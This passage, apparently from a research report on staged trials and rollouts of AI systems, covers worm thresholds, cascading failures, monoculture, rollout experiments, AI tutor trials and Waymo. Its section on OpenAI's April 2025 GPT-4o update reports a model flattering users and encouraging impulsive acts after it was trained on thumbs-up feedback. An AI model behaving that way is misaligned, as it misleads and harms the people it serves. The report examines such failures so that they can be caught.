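If observers recognise only one case in ten, the assistant has a 33% chance of reaching the last stage, and the average number of people harmed rises to about 3,300. Adding a stage of one million users before the last one reduces that average to about 43. Jumping from 100,000 users to 100 million is a bad idea when people overlook most cases, however well the company ran the first trial.

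### Delayed harms

All these figures assume the harm appears before the stage ends. Suppose using the assistant every day for three years leaves one person in 100 unable to do some part of their job without it. A three-year trial of 300 people would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, while a one-year trial would find none, even with 300,000 people.

Adding users therefore cannot make up for a lack of time. If the company opens a new stage every three months, it will reach all 100 million users within a year, two years before the first case appears. Testing on early users gives a useful warning only if everyone else has to wait, and few companies would wait three years to learn about a harm that may not exist.

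### How an upgrade weakens the evidence

Suppose 1,000 people use the assistant for 30 months, the company upgrades it every month, and nobody comes to harm. Only 1,000 of the 30,000 months of use involved the latest version, and on that evidence alone, the upper limit on its monthly harm rate is 3 in 1,000. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would require counting the months spent on earlier versions too.

The older evidence should still count in part, since most of the program stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much. In their example, a self-driving car has completed 1,000 winter driving scenarios without failure, and an assessor wants to know whether it will fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident,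 before seeing any results, that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000. They then calculate the lowest confidence in meeting the summer target that is consistent with those beliefs and the test results. The 1,000 winter scenarios provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

In this example the software stays fixed and the weather changes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so the figure of 120 is only a rough guide to the effect of an upgrade. An upgrade could easily be worse, because there are good statistics on the weather but few on how a new version of an AI model will behave. Suppose an upgrade has a 10% chance of introducing a fault that harms one user in 1,000. This adds an average risk of 1 in 10,000, as large as the risk that a clean trial of 30,000 people had ruled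 out.

The trial is meant to find faults and repair them, so it would be foolish to stop upgrading. But each repair produces a version that nobody has tried. A company could reduce this problem by making small repairs in batches and ending each stage with a period in which it changes nothing.

### Harms that appear only at scale

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides the evaluation of AI into three layers: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and its effects on society. For misinformation, testers can measure how often a model states falsehoods, and then whether users believe them. Whether people stop trusting the news depends on how many of them use such models and what other sources they have. A town trial covers human use well, but it can easily miss the effects on society.

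A worm shows how completely a small trial can miss a harm. Suppose each infected system contacts 20 others, chosen at random, and infects a quarter of those that run the same algorithm. If s is the share of all systems that run it, the reproduction number is

R = 20 × s × ¼ = 5s

When R is below one, an outbreak that begins with one system infects 1 / (1 − R) systems on average, including the first. When R is above one, a large outbreak infects a fraction z of the systems that run the algorithm, where

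z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

| Share running the algorithm | R | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | Dies out after 1.3 systems on average |
| 10% | 0.5 | Dies out after 2 systems on average |
| 20% | 1 | Threshold |
| 25% | 1.25 | Can infect 37% of adopters |
| 60% | 3 | Can infect 94% of adopters |

In a trial on 5% of systems, the worm usually infects nothing beyond the first machine, and repeating the trial a hundred times would give the same reassuring result. At 60% adoption, it can infect nearly every adopter, although about one outbreak in twenty still dies out early by chance. The algorithm and the worm are the same in both cases, so observers could inspect every infected machine in the trial without finding any sign of a potential epidemic.

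An upgrade can also change the threshold. If a new version of the assistant contacts 100 other systems instead of 20, the threshold falls to 4%, and R is already 1.25 at a 5% share.

This example gives some reason to hold the trial in a single town rather than spread the same number of users across the country. If 60% of the town's systems run the assistant, and 15 of each system's 20 contacts are in the town, then R within the town is 15 × 0.6 × ¼ = 2.25. The town could then have its own epidemic, and people elsewhere would learn something important from it. But if only two of the 20 contacts are local, R within the town is 0.3, which is too low to sustain an epidemic. Software often has contacts all over the world, so a town is a better place to study a harm that spreads through schools or shops than one that spreads through the internet.

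### Networks that depend on each other

A fault can also spread without copying itself, because one system needs another to work. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) model two such networks in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. In their illustration, each power station depends on one computer to control it, and that computer depends on the same station for electricity.

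Suppose some stations fail. This cuts other stations off from the main part of the power network, and in the model they stop working too. The computers that relied on any of these stations then fail, which breaks up the computer network. More stations lose their computers, and the process repeats until the failures stop or nothing is left.

In a single random network, a large connected part survives as long as the remaining stations have more than one link each on average. Two interdependent networks need an average of about 2.46. The figures below show the difference for networks with four links per node (a station or a computer), using Buldyrev and colleagues' equations for very large networks.

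| Nodes that fail at first | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

Engineers who tested the interdependent networks with failures of 10% and 30% would see them perform almost as well as a single network. Those tests would give the engineers little warning of the collapse between 38% and 39%.

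A single network with a few hubs, which are nodes with very many links, tends to survive random failures because most failures hit unimportant nodes. Networks that depend on each other lose this protection, because a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node does.

The model is more fragile than most real systems because every node depends completely on its partner, and nobody has a backup generator or can run a station by hand. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) also covers networks with only partial dependence. However, *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (2023) describes how networks laid out across a map can be vulnerable to very small local failures. In such a network, a wider collapse could start in the trial town.

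The main difficulty for a small trial is that dependence builds up over time. During the trial, a builder whose software assistant stops working can still phone the supplier. If every supplier later closes its phone line, the same fault will stop the builder's work. The trial therefore measures how well the town copes with faults while it still has backups, which may not last.

### The software monoculture argument and its critics

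Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, made the best-known argument against letting everyone run the same software. Microsoft Windows then had about 94% of the American market for consumer operating systems, so a worm written for Windows could expect to find it on most of the consumer computers it reached. Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy (having spare machines) from diversity (having different kinds of machine). Spare machines protect against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that works on all of them.

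The report's publisher, a trade association, had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the government's antitrust case, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the argument applies to any dominant product. Geer told InternetNews, in *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, that a world running only Linux, a free rival to Windows, would be just as bad.

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010), who co-wrote the 2003 report, found three weaknesses in its argument. He pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, which is one reason large worms have reached only a small fraction of possible victims. Diversity is also expensive, and one system that experts have secured may be safer than two that nobody understands well. Finally, he thought two kinds of system were little better than one,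 contrasting them with South American potatoes, which owe their resilience to hundreds of varieties.

The worm example suggests that he was too pessimistic about having only a few suppliers. If everyone uses one supplier, R is 5 and the worm can infect 99% of all systems. With two equal suppliers and a worm that works on only one of them, it can infect about 45%, and with three, about 23%. With six, each supplier's share is below the 20% threshold and the outbreak dies out. Two suppliers are therefore much better than one but still far from safe, and a determined attacker could write a worm for each.

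Getting to six may be impossible. Bradner (2004) called the warnings about monoculture "accurate but irrelevant", because he could not think of more than three operating systems that an organisation might realistically use. The six would also need to have different faults. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) describes earlier experiments in which separate teams wrote their own versions of the same program. This improved reliability, but the versions did not fail as independently as the researchers had hoped. And if six brands of assistant all run on the same AI model, a worm that exploits that model can spread among them as if they were one brand.

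The US Air Force decided in the 2000s to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop that considered the security risks. The experts thought uniformity would help against attacks on badly configured machines, which they believed were the most common kind, because specialists could set up one configuration properly. They also thought it would make attacks on flaws in the software itself more dangerous. They advised the Air Force to go ahead, but to have each computer randomly rearrange how its programs sit in memory, so that an attack that works on one machine usually fails on the next. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defends this combination as a sensible policy. Its drawback is that a failed attack often crashes the program,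 which is a problem for users such as hospitals that need it to keep running.

### One algorithm for every employer

A shared algorithm can also do harm without any fault or attack. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider two firms that each want to hire one person. Each can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the best remaining applicant on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, both firms can have good reason to choose the algorithm even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

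For example, suppose three applicants are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own recruiter puts the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (The rankings here follow the Mallows model, a standard way to describe errors in rankings, which Kleinberg and Raghavan also use.)

| Firm A uses | Firm B uses | Average value to A | Average value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
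| Its recruiter | Its recruiter | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| The algorithm | Its recruiter | 6.38 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | The algorithm | 6.18 | 6.18 |

Firm A gains by switching to the algorithm, and Firm B then does better by switching too, but both end up slightly worse off than when they started. When the algorithm overrates a weak applicant, the firm that chooses second has no separate assessment that could correct the mistake.

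A pilot at Firm A alone would show that the algorithm improved hiring by almost 3%, but full release would make hiring about 0.5% worse. The pilot would miss this harm even if it ran for years and measured everything perfectly, because the harm depends on whether the other firm also uses the algorithm.

The loss in this example is tiny, and later work suggests that such losses are limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when firms choose their own sources of advice, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what the best arrangement would achieve. This holds for any number of firms, as long as each ranking is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. The bound still allows a loss of up to half the value, which would be terrible.

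*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) rejects the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs stays the same, so does the number of people without one, though they may be different people. The paper takes more seriously the worry that a shared algorithm will keep choosing familiar kinds of applicant, so employers never discover that it has underrated the others. A short trial would probably not reveal this mistake either, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

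### The adversary who waits

The rule of three assumes that harm occurs at random, but attackers choose when to strike, and a small trial is usually a bad time for an attack. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, says common products suffer more from malicious code because they are more attractive targets and infections spread faster among them. Both are reasons for an attacker to wait until a product is popular.

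Suppose an attacker finds a flaw during a trial with 10,000 users. Using it immediately would reach at most 10,000 systems and show the company what to repair. Suppose the attacker instead waits two years for a release to 100 million users, and each month there is a 10% chance that somebody else finds the flaw and the company fixes it. The flaw has about an 8% chance of surviving, so waiting will probably fail. But the attacker's expected reach is still up to 8 million systems, 800 times the most that an immediate attack could reach.

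Some attackers, such as petty criminals, will not wait for the wide release, because they want money soon and may worry that a rival will use the flaw first. A trial without attacks is therefore some evidence about common crime, but very little about a patient and well-funded attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service. Schneider's workshop report adds that a hostile state is unlikely to use its subtlest attacks while obvious ones still work, so current attacks are a poor guide to future ones.

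Large numbers also help the attacker. Geer's 2005 article *monoculture on the back of the envelope* uses the formula for rare harms to calculate the risk to a firm with 5,000 staff, where one infected computer can infect all the rest. If each person has a 1 in 7,200 chance of letting the infection in, the firm has an even chance of being infected. At the same risk per person, a pilot in an office of 50 people would have a less than 1% chance of being infected.

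### What can fill the gaps

Observers can use a small trial to measure the components of a harm before the whole harm is visible. In the worm example, they could count how many systems each assistant contacts and test, on isolated machines, how often an infection succeeds. They could then calculate R for any level of adoption. If they found 20 contacts and an infection rate between 15% and 35%, the adoption threshold would lie between 14% and 33%. In laboratories, researchers have since measured how malicious instructions spread among AI agents.

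Computer simulations can do the same for networks too complicated for a formula. Geer's article cites simulations by Sean Gorman and colleagues in which the damage rose sharply once a single platform reached 43% of the network. The figure could be very different for another network. *Diversity as defense* (2004), a discussion among network engineers on the NANOG mailing list, notes that the Code Red worm did heavy damage even though the type of server it attacked made up less than a quarter of the total.

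Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict rare misbehaviour by AI models across more requests than a trial can test. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once, so they measure the probability that each request succeeds instead of recording a single answer. They then extrapolate from the highest probabilities. Suppose the highest probability is 0.01% among 100 requests and 0.1% among 1,000. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 9.2 and 6.9, a ratio of three-quarters. The method assumes that this ratio stays the same for each tenfold increase in the number of requests, which gives a highest probability of 0.56% among 10,000 requests and 2.1% among 100,000.

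Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, about a third of the forecasts were too low. They did not study what happens when users make new kinds of requests or attackers adapt to the model, so the method helps with rare harms but does little about attackers who wait until wide release.

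A better answer to that adversary is to pay people to attack the product during the trial. These attackers have no reason to wait, since they earn their money by reporting flaws. They can still miss flaws that nobody on the team thought to look for. The team should also attack a simulated full release, because its worms will die out in a 5% trial.

Caps on scale limit the damage from whatever the testers missed. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives an example from aviation. An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more over its lifetime, but test pilots might make only 1,000 before it enters service. Nobody can show from 1,000 flights that the next 100 million will be safe. Regulators need only enough confidence for the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying. If nothing fails in that time, those months provide the evidence for flying a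 larger fleet for the next six.

For the worm, a cautious regulator would hold adoption below 14%, the lowest plausible threshold, until better measurements were available. The cap would have to cover every product that relies on the same model, and the regulator would have to recalculate it after any upgrade that let the assistant contact more systems. Raising this cap would also be much harder to justify than raising the limit on an aircraft fleet. Years of safe use at 10% are almost no guide to what would happen at 30%, so the regulator would need measurements and simulations as well as a clean record.

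Monitoring after release can catch harms that only appear at full scale, if the response is fast enough. If R is 3 and each infected system takes an hour to infect the next ones, a worm that starts on one system will reach more than a million in 13 hours, so a weekly report to the regulator would come too late. But if the monitoring software automatically disconnects an infected system after it has contacted six others instead of 20, R falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. The company would need to build and test that mechanism before the wide release, and accept that it will sometimes disconnect a healthy customer by mistake.

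## Randomised experiments: staged software releases and pilot programmes

Large software companies already test changes on small groups every day, in staged rollouts that often start with about 1% of users. If a computer picks those users at random, each stage is also an experiment. Users with and without the update otherwise differ only by chance, so a large difference in their results almost certainly comes from the update.

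A trial in a single town has no randomly chosen comparison group. Researchers who test AI in schools create one by choosing at random which classrooms or courses use it. Some have also studied what happens when a government expands a successful pilot.

### How a staged rollout works as an experiment

Suppose the company that makes the AI assistant has 100,000 offices as customers and wants to update the part that reads invoices. In a normal week, 5% of offices find a misread invoice. The update would raise this to 6%, but nobody knows that yet.

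1. A computer picks 1,000 offices at random and installs the update there. The other 99,000 form the comparison group.
2. The company compares the two groups on measures that it chose beforehand, such as misread invoices, crashes and complaints.
3. If the updated offices do worse by more than a set limit, the company withdraws the update.
4. Otherwise it widens the release, perhaps to 5%, then 20%, then 50%.
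5. If the update still looks sound at 50%, everybody gets it.

The 1% stage can catch a disaster, such as an update that crashes every computer, but it is poor at measuring small harms. With 1,000 updated offices, the estimated difference has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the company would probably miss a rise from 5% to 6%. With 50,000 offices in each group, the margin is about 0.3 points and the rise would be clear. An even split gives the most precise comparison, because beyond 50% the shrinking comparison group makes the estimate less precise.

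Mao and Bojinov (2021), in *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation*, want the final version of any feature to go through at least one stage in which 50% of users receive it. They add that, strictly, a feature that changes during the release should start again from the first stage. In practice, people often assume it doesn't change.

The company also needs to decide in advance when to stop. If it checks the results ten times and withdraws the update the first time a difference passes the usual 5% test of significance, it has about a 19% chance of withdrawing a harmless update. Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) combines such a test with a limit on how far the release may widen, set so that the chance of total losses exceeding a chosen amount stays below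 a chosen level.

### An algorithm that decides when to widen

Many companies have expanded their releases by rule of thumb. Apple's App Store, for example, offered developers a fixed seven-day schedule. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, proposed an algorithm that sets the size of each stage from the results so far. The company chooses a budget (the most harm it will accept over the whole release) and a tolerance (the chance it will accept of exceeding that budget). The algorithm is designed to reach the 50% stage as fast as those two limits allow.

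With a tolerance of 5% spread evenly over ten stages, each stage may carry a risk of

1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.5%

Suppose the company has £400 of its budget left. Results so far suggest that the update costs £0.50 per user, with a standard error of £0.50. To keep the risk at 0.5%, the algorithm has to allow for a loss 2.6 standard errors worse than the estimate:

users × (0.50 + 2.6 × 0.50) ≤ 400

The next stage can have about 220 users. If more data cut the standard error to £0.10, the limit would rise to about 530, even though the update looks just as bad as before. (The full algorithm also allows for differences between individual users and for uncertainty about how much the company has already lost.)

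Li, Mao and Bojinov simulated releases with ten stages and 500 users available at each. As long as the update's average effect stayed the same, losses exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, below the 5% tolerance. The algorithm failed to control the risk in simulations where the update started harmless and became worse at every stage, because it used the earlier stages to predict the next one.

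A harm that depends on scale behaves like that last update. The algorithm also assumes that one user's results don't depend on whether anyone else has the update, which is false for a worm or an assistant that screens job applicants. And its budget covers only the costs the company measures, which may leave out externalities.

The algorithm deals better with upgrades. When the simulated update began badly and later improved, a small budget could run out too early. Holding some of the budget back for later stages made the overall release faster. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen a very similar schedule for one six-stage release without using the algorithm, so the algorithm may mostly formalise what careful engineers were already doing.

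### Microsoft's Gandalf

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitored updates to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Azure's engineers were installing more than 300 updates a day. Each update went first to test machines, then to small "canary" and pilot regions, and then to larger regions.

Azure extended its updates region by region instead of choosing machines at random, so Gandalf had no proper comparison group for working out which update, if any, had caused a fault. When a machine developed a fault, Gandalf counted it against the machine's recent updates, and discounted faults of the same kind that had appeared before the update. It then checked whether the fault occurred mainly on machines with the update. One part of the system looked for immediate faults and could reach a decision in about five minutes. A slower part looked back over 30 days,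 since some faults took more than a day to appear.

Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software on the machines that run customers' programs. About 8% of its alarms were false. Li, Cheng and colleagues report that it missed nothing, but they counted a miss only when a bad update caused a serious outage, so it may have missed smaller faults. It blocked 99.2% of the suspicious updates before they reached the main regions.

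For the services that customers use to manage their machines, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. It therefore caught 37 of 39 faults, about 95%. The paper gives this share as 99.8%, which is roughly the share of approved updates that were sound.

People could still overrule Gandalf. In one case it stopped an update in the canary regions, but the team responsible believed the failures were unrelated and asked for the release to continue. Gandalf stopped the update again in the pilot regions, and this time the team investigated and found that the update had caused the failures. A company that is sure of its product would put the same pressure on a town trial, which would probably have no second automatic alarm.

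Gandalf worked well because crashes are easy to recognise and usually happen soon after an update, but AI assistants can also do harm without causing any machine to malfunction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

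OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests. The company ran automated evaluations and safety checks, and had its own experts spend time talking to the model. It then gave the model to a small number of users in a randomised comparison, and they liked the new version. The comparison measured how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used the product.

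Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model because its metrics were good, despite the unease of a few testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

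A larger test would not have helped, because people often like flattery and more users would only have made OpenAI more certain that they liked the update. OpenAI had also started to reward the model partly for earning thumbs up, and then used thumbs up to judge whether the model had improved, so the test shared a weakness with the training. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

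The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and of the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company thinks that together they may have made the model flatter users. An upgrade therefore needs to be tested as a whole, even when each part has already been tested.

The withdrawal went fairly well. OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the full release, changed the model's instructions that night, and needed about 24 hours to restore the old version. But nobody could take back the advice people had already followed. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, and to add an early phase for volunteers who want to give direct feedback. Applying the first change to the town trial would mean letting observers stop the assistant when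 something seems wrong, even if they cannot yet measure it.

### Trials of AI tutors

Four randomised trials that appeared in 2026 tested AI tutors on students. They report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and year group, Google and its partners randomly chose half the maths classes to use a version of the Gemini chatbot that mostly asks pupils questions instead of giving answers. Teachers introduced the topic, pupils worked with the chatbot in pairs, and the class then discussed what it had learned. After eight weeks, the classes with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the other classes on a test that an outside firm wrote and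 marked. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

The schools had more help than most schools would get. Each had a monitor who charged the tablets and fixed technical problems. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, also credits the education ministry's support. Google upgraded the chatbot from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro after six weeks, so the trial did not measure the effect of either version alone. Google defends this as realistic, since any school would use the latest version, but a school adopting Gemini today is using something the trial did not test.

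*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. The study randomly assigned some year groups to use Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo in their remedial maths sessions. Scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all the pupils tried the tutor, but few used it much. The typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and in the second year only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

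Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested an AI tutor with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American public university (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). When they compared sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses the fall was 0.29 standard deviations, but this evidence is weaker because the result passes only a lenient test of significance. Students with the tutor also took part much less in the course's online system. The losses were larger among students whose parents had not been to university.

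Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result a month later in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They let instructors design their own AI tools, and randomly chose which classes would start using them immediately and which a term later. Exam scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, with every class weighted equally. The exams were supervised and taken without AI, so students could not have used the tools to answer the questions.

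| Trial | Students | How they used AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,763 pupils, Sierra Leone | In lessons that teachers planned and led | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Remedial pupils in 18 schools, Tennessee | When they chose to, during maths practice | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates, one university | Through a tutor added to their course | −0.37 (same course), −0.29 (all courses) |
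| Li, Bray and colleagues | 7,200 students, 19 universities | Through tools that their instructors designed | +0.26 |

### Does a result in one community hold in another?

Some of this disagreement may be due to chance. The Tennessee result falls within the Sierra Leone trial's margin of error, so those two trials may not conflict. The two university results, +0.26 and −0.29, are harder to reconcile. If the true effects were equal, a gap this wide would appear in only about one in a hundred pairs of trials. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports a similar contrast between two studies by one researcher, in which one AI tutor engaged middle-school pupils and another put college students off their work.

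Suppose the true effect varies from place to place with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is roughly what the four results suggest. Even a perfect measurement in one town would then predict the effect in the next only to within

1.96 × √2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.55

After one town gained 0.26, the next could lose 0.29. Adding more people to the first trial would not narrow this range. Trials in five towns would narrow it only to about 0.43, but they would also show that results vary between towns, which a trial in one town can't do.

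The results most likely differed because of how teachers and students used the tools. Results were good where teachers built AI into their lessons and poor where students simply had access to it. But the trials also differed in country, age group, product and type of exam, so four results are too few to confirm this explanation. Li, Bray and colleagues could not tell which of their instructors' 33 kinds of tool had helped.

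An experiment in India comes closer to isolating the cause. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, gave Khan Academy to all 83 schools in their study and tested whether stronger support for using it would raise learning. They found large gains. They argue that such software often disappoints at scale because schools struggle to fit it into the timetable and are unsure that it works, rather than because the software is bad.

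Observers of the town trial should therefore record how firms use the assistant as well as whether it helped. Bartanen (2026) makes a related point about universities in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* He writes that every instructor is now trying out AI informally, but that their choices are so specific to their own courses and institutions that others can learn little from them.

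### Why successful pilots fail at scale

In Kenya, a charity's pilot showed that extra teachers on short contracts raised pupils' test scores, and the government decided to hire thousands of them. Tessa Bold and colleagues, in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (2018), randomly assigned schools across the country to receive a contract teacher through a charity, one through the education ministry, or no extra teacher. Scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools but hardly changed in the ministry's.

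A pilot's results may not hold at scale if its organisers chose unusually promising places. Bold and colleagues could rule out this explanation for the gap because they drew lots between schools in the same regions. The gap arose partly because the ministry often paid its teachers late, and partly because of the programme's size. The national scheme alarmed the teachers' union, which campaigned for the new teachers to get permanent jobs, while a small pilot with a few dozen contract teachers would not have provoked such opposition.

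In other cases the choice of places matters. Google left out classes with many pupils under 13 if their schools had no room to move those pupils elsewhere. Oreopoulos and Low dropped a school that did not have enough staff to run remedial maths. Both decisions were reasonable for a trial, but a national programme would have to include crowded and understaffed schools.

Pilots can also look better than they were because people hear mainly about the successes. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos studied nudges, small changes such as a reminder letter that encourage people to act. In trials from academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who acted by 8.7 percentage points on average. In 126 trials by two American teams that worked with government, covering 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap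 to journals' preference for striking results, a bias that small trials make worse.

Significant results from small trials tend to be exaggerated, because an estimate has to be large by luck to reach significance. Suppose a nudge's true effect is a gain of 1.4 points and a trial has a standard error of 4. The result is significant only if it exceeds about 7.8 points, and the average gain among significant trials is about 9.5. With a standard error of 0.5, that average would be about 1.6, which is close to the truth. If ten towns each tried an AI product and the sellers advertised only the best result, they would mislead buyers in the same way. Registering every trial before it starts makes such selective reporting harder.

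### When users affect one another

Even a perfect randomised trial, like the pilot of a shared hiring algorithm, can mislead when one person's use of a technology changes another's results. Suppose a lottery gives half the job seekers in a town an AI assistant that writes their applications. After three months, 24% of those with the assistant have found work, compared with 16% of those without it. The assistant seems to have raised employment by eight percentage points.

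Now suppose that in a similar town without the assistant, 20% found work. Then the assistant created no jobs. It raised the chance of finding work by four percentage points for half the job seekers and lowered it by four for the other half, because they were competing for the same vacancies. If the company gives the assistant to everybody, the share who find work will stay at 20%.

Standard tests of chatbots are badly suited to finding effects on society. Wang, Cooper and Eby (2024), in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, criticise developers for studying individual users and assuming that what is good for each of them is good for society. ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users within about two months of its launch, and schools and employers had to rewrite their rules quickly. Wang and colleagues recommend longer studies of groups and institutions that include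 fieldwork and involve people who do not use the product.

Tests on individuals can still give an early warning. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a system that works better for some groups of users than for others may later have unequal effects on society. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at maths gained most. Google estimates that a pupil who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. If every school used the chatbot in the same way, the gap between strong and weak pupils would probably widen.

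Researchers can measure effects on non-users by randomising twice. They first randomly assign towns to have no users, a few or many, and then randomly choose the users within each town. Comparing non-users in towns with many users to people in towns with none shows how much the non-users gain or lose. In the job example, this comparison would reveal the missing four points. The method costs far more because it needs dozens of towns instead of one. It also works only if most of the effects stay within each town, which would no longer be true of the job seekers' assistant once people began to apply for jobs in the next town.

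## Supervised trials: self-driving cars in chosen cities and regulatory sandboxes

Self-driving taxis are the longest community trial of an AI technology. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began carrying the public in a few suburbs in 2017 and now operates in about 15 American cities. Regulators can restrict or stop the service. The cities were not chosen at random, so researchers have to compare the cars with human drivers on the same streets. Regulatory sandboxes put firms in other industries under similar supervision.

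### From the suburbs of Phoenix to 15 cities

Waymo first invited "early riders" from the suburbs around Phoenix, Arizona, and kept an employee at the wheel. The wide streets and dry weather there make driving easier. In October 2020, Waymo opened rides to the public in part of the area with no employee in the car. In the first million miles without a driver, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind people would normally report to the police.

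California added stages of its own. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where driverless cars may operate, and its Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers, at first only for free. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists the stages of Waymo's approval. Waymo applied in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco and part of the neighbouring county, and got permission eight months later. The regulators added parts of Los Angeles in March 2024, San José in May 2025, and more of northern and southern California in August 2026.

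In some cities, the stages of release have become short. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported on 2 September that Waymo was gradually admitting people who had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Six weeks later, anyone in San Diego or Tampa could hail a car, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

A faster rollout is reasonable if the new city resembles the old ones, since the software already has a long record. Denver is a harder case because Waymo's published crash comparison covers five areas with hardly any snow and so provides almost no evidence about driving in a Colorado winter.

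### How many miles are enough?

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Americans then suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, cars that had killed nobody would need

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

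to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take over 12 years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer would take about 11 billion miles.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the first target. But that target assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. Its record therefore cannot yet show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. Injuries are common enough for a comparison, and Waymo's safety data give the following totals, regardless of who was at fault.

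| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
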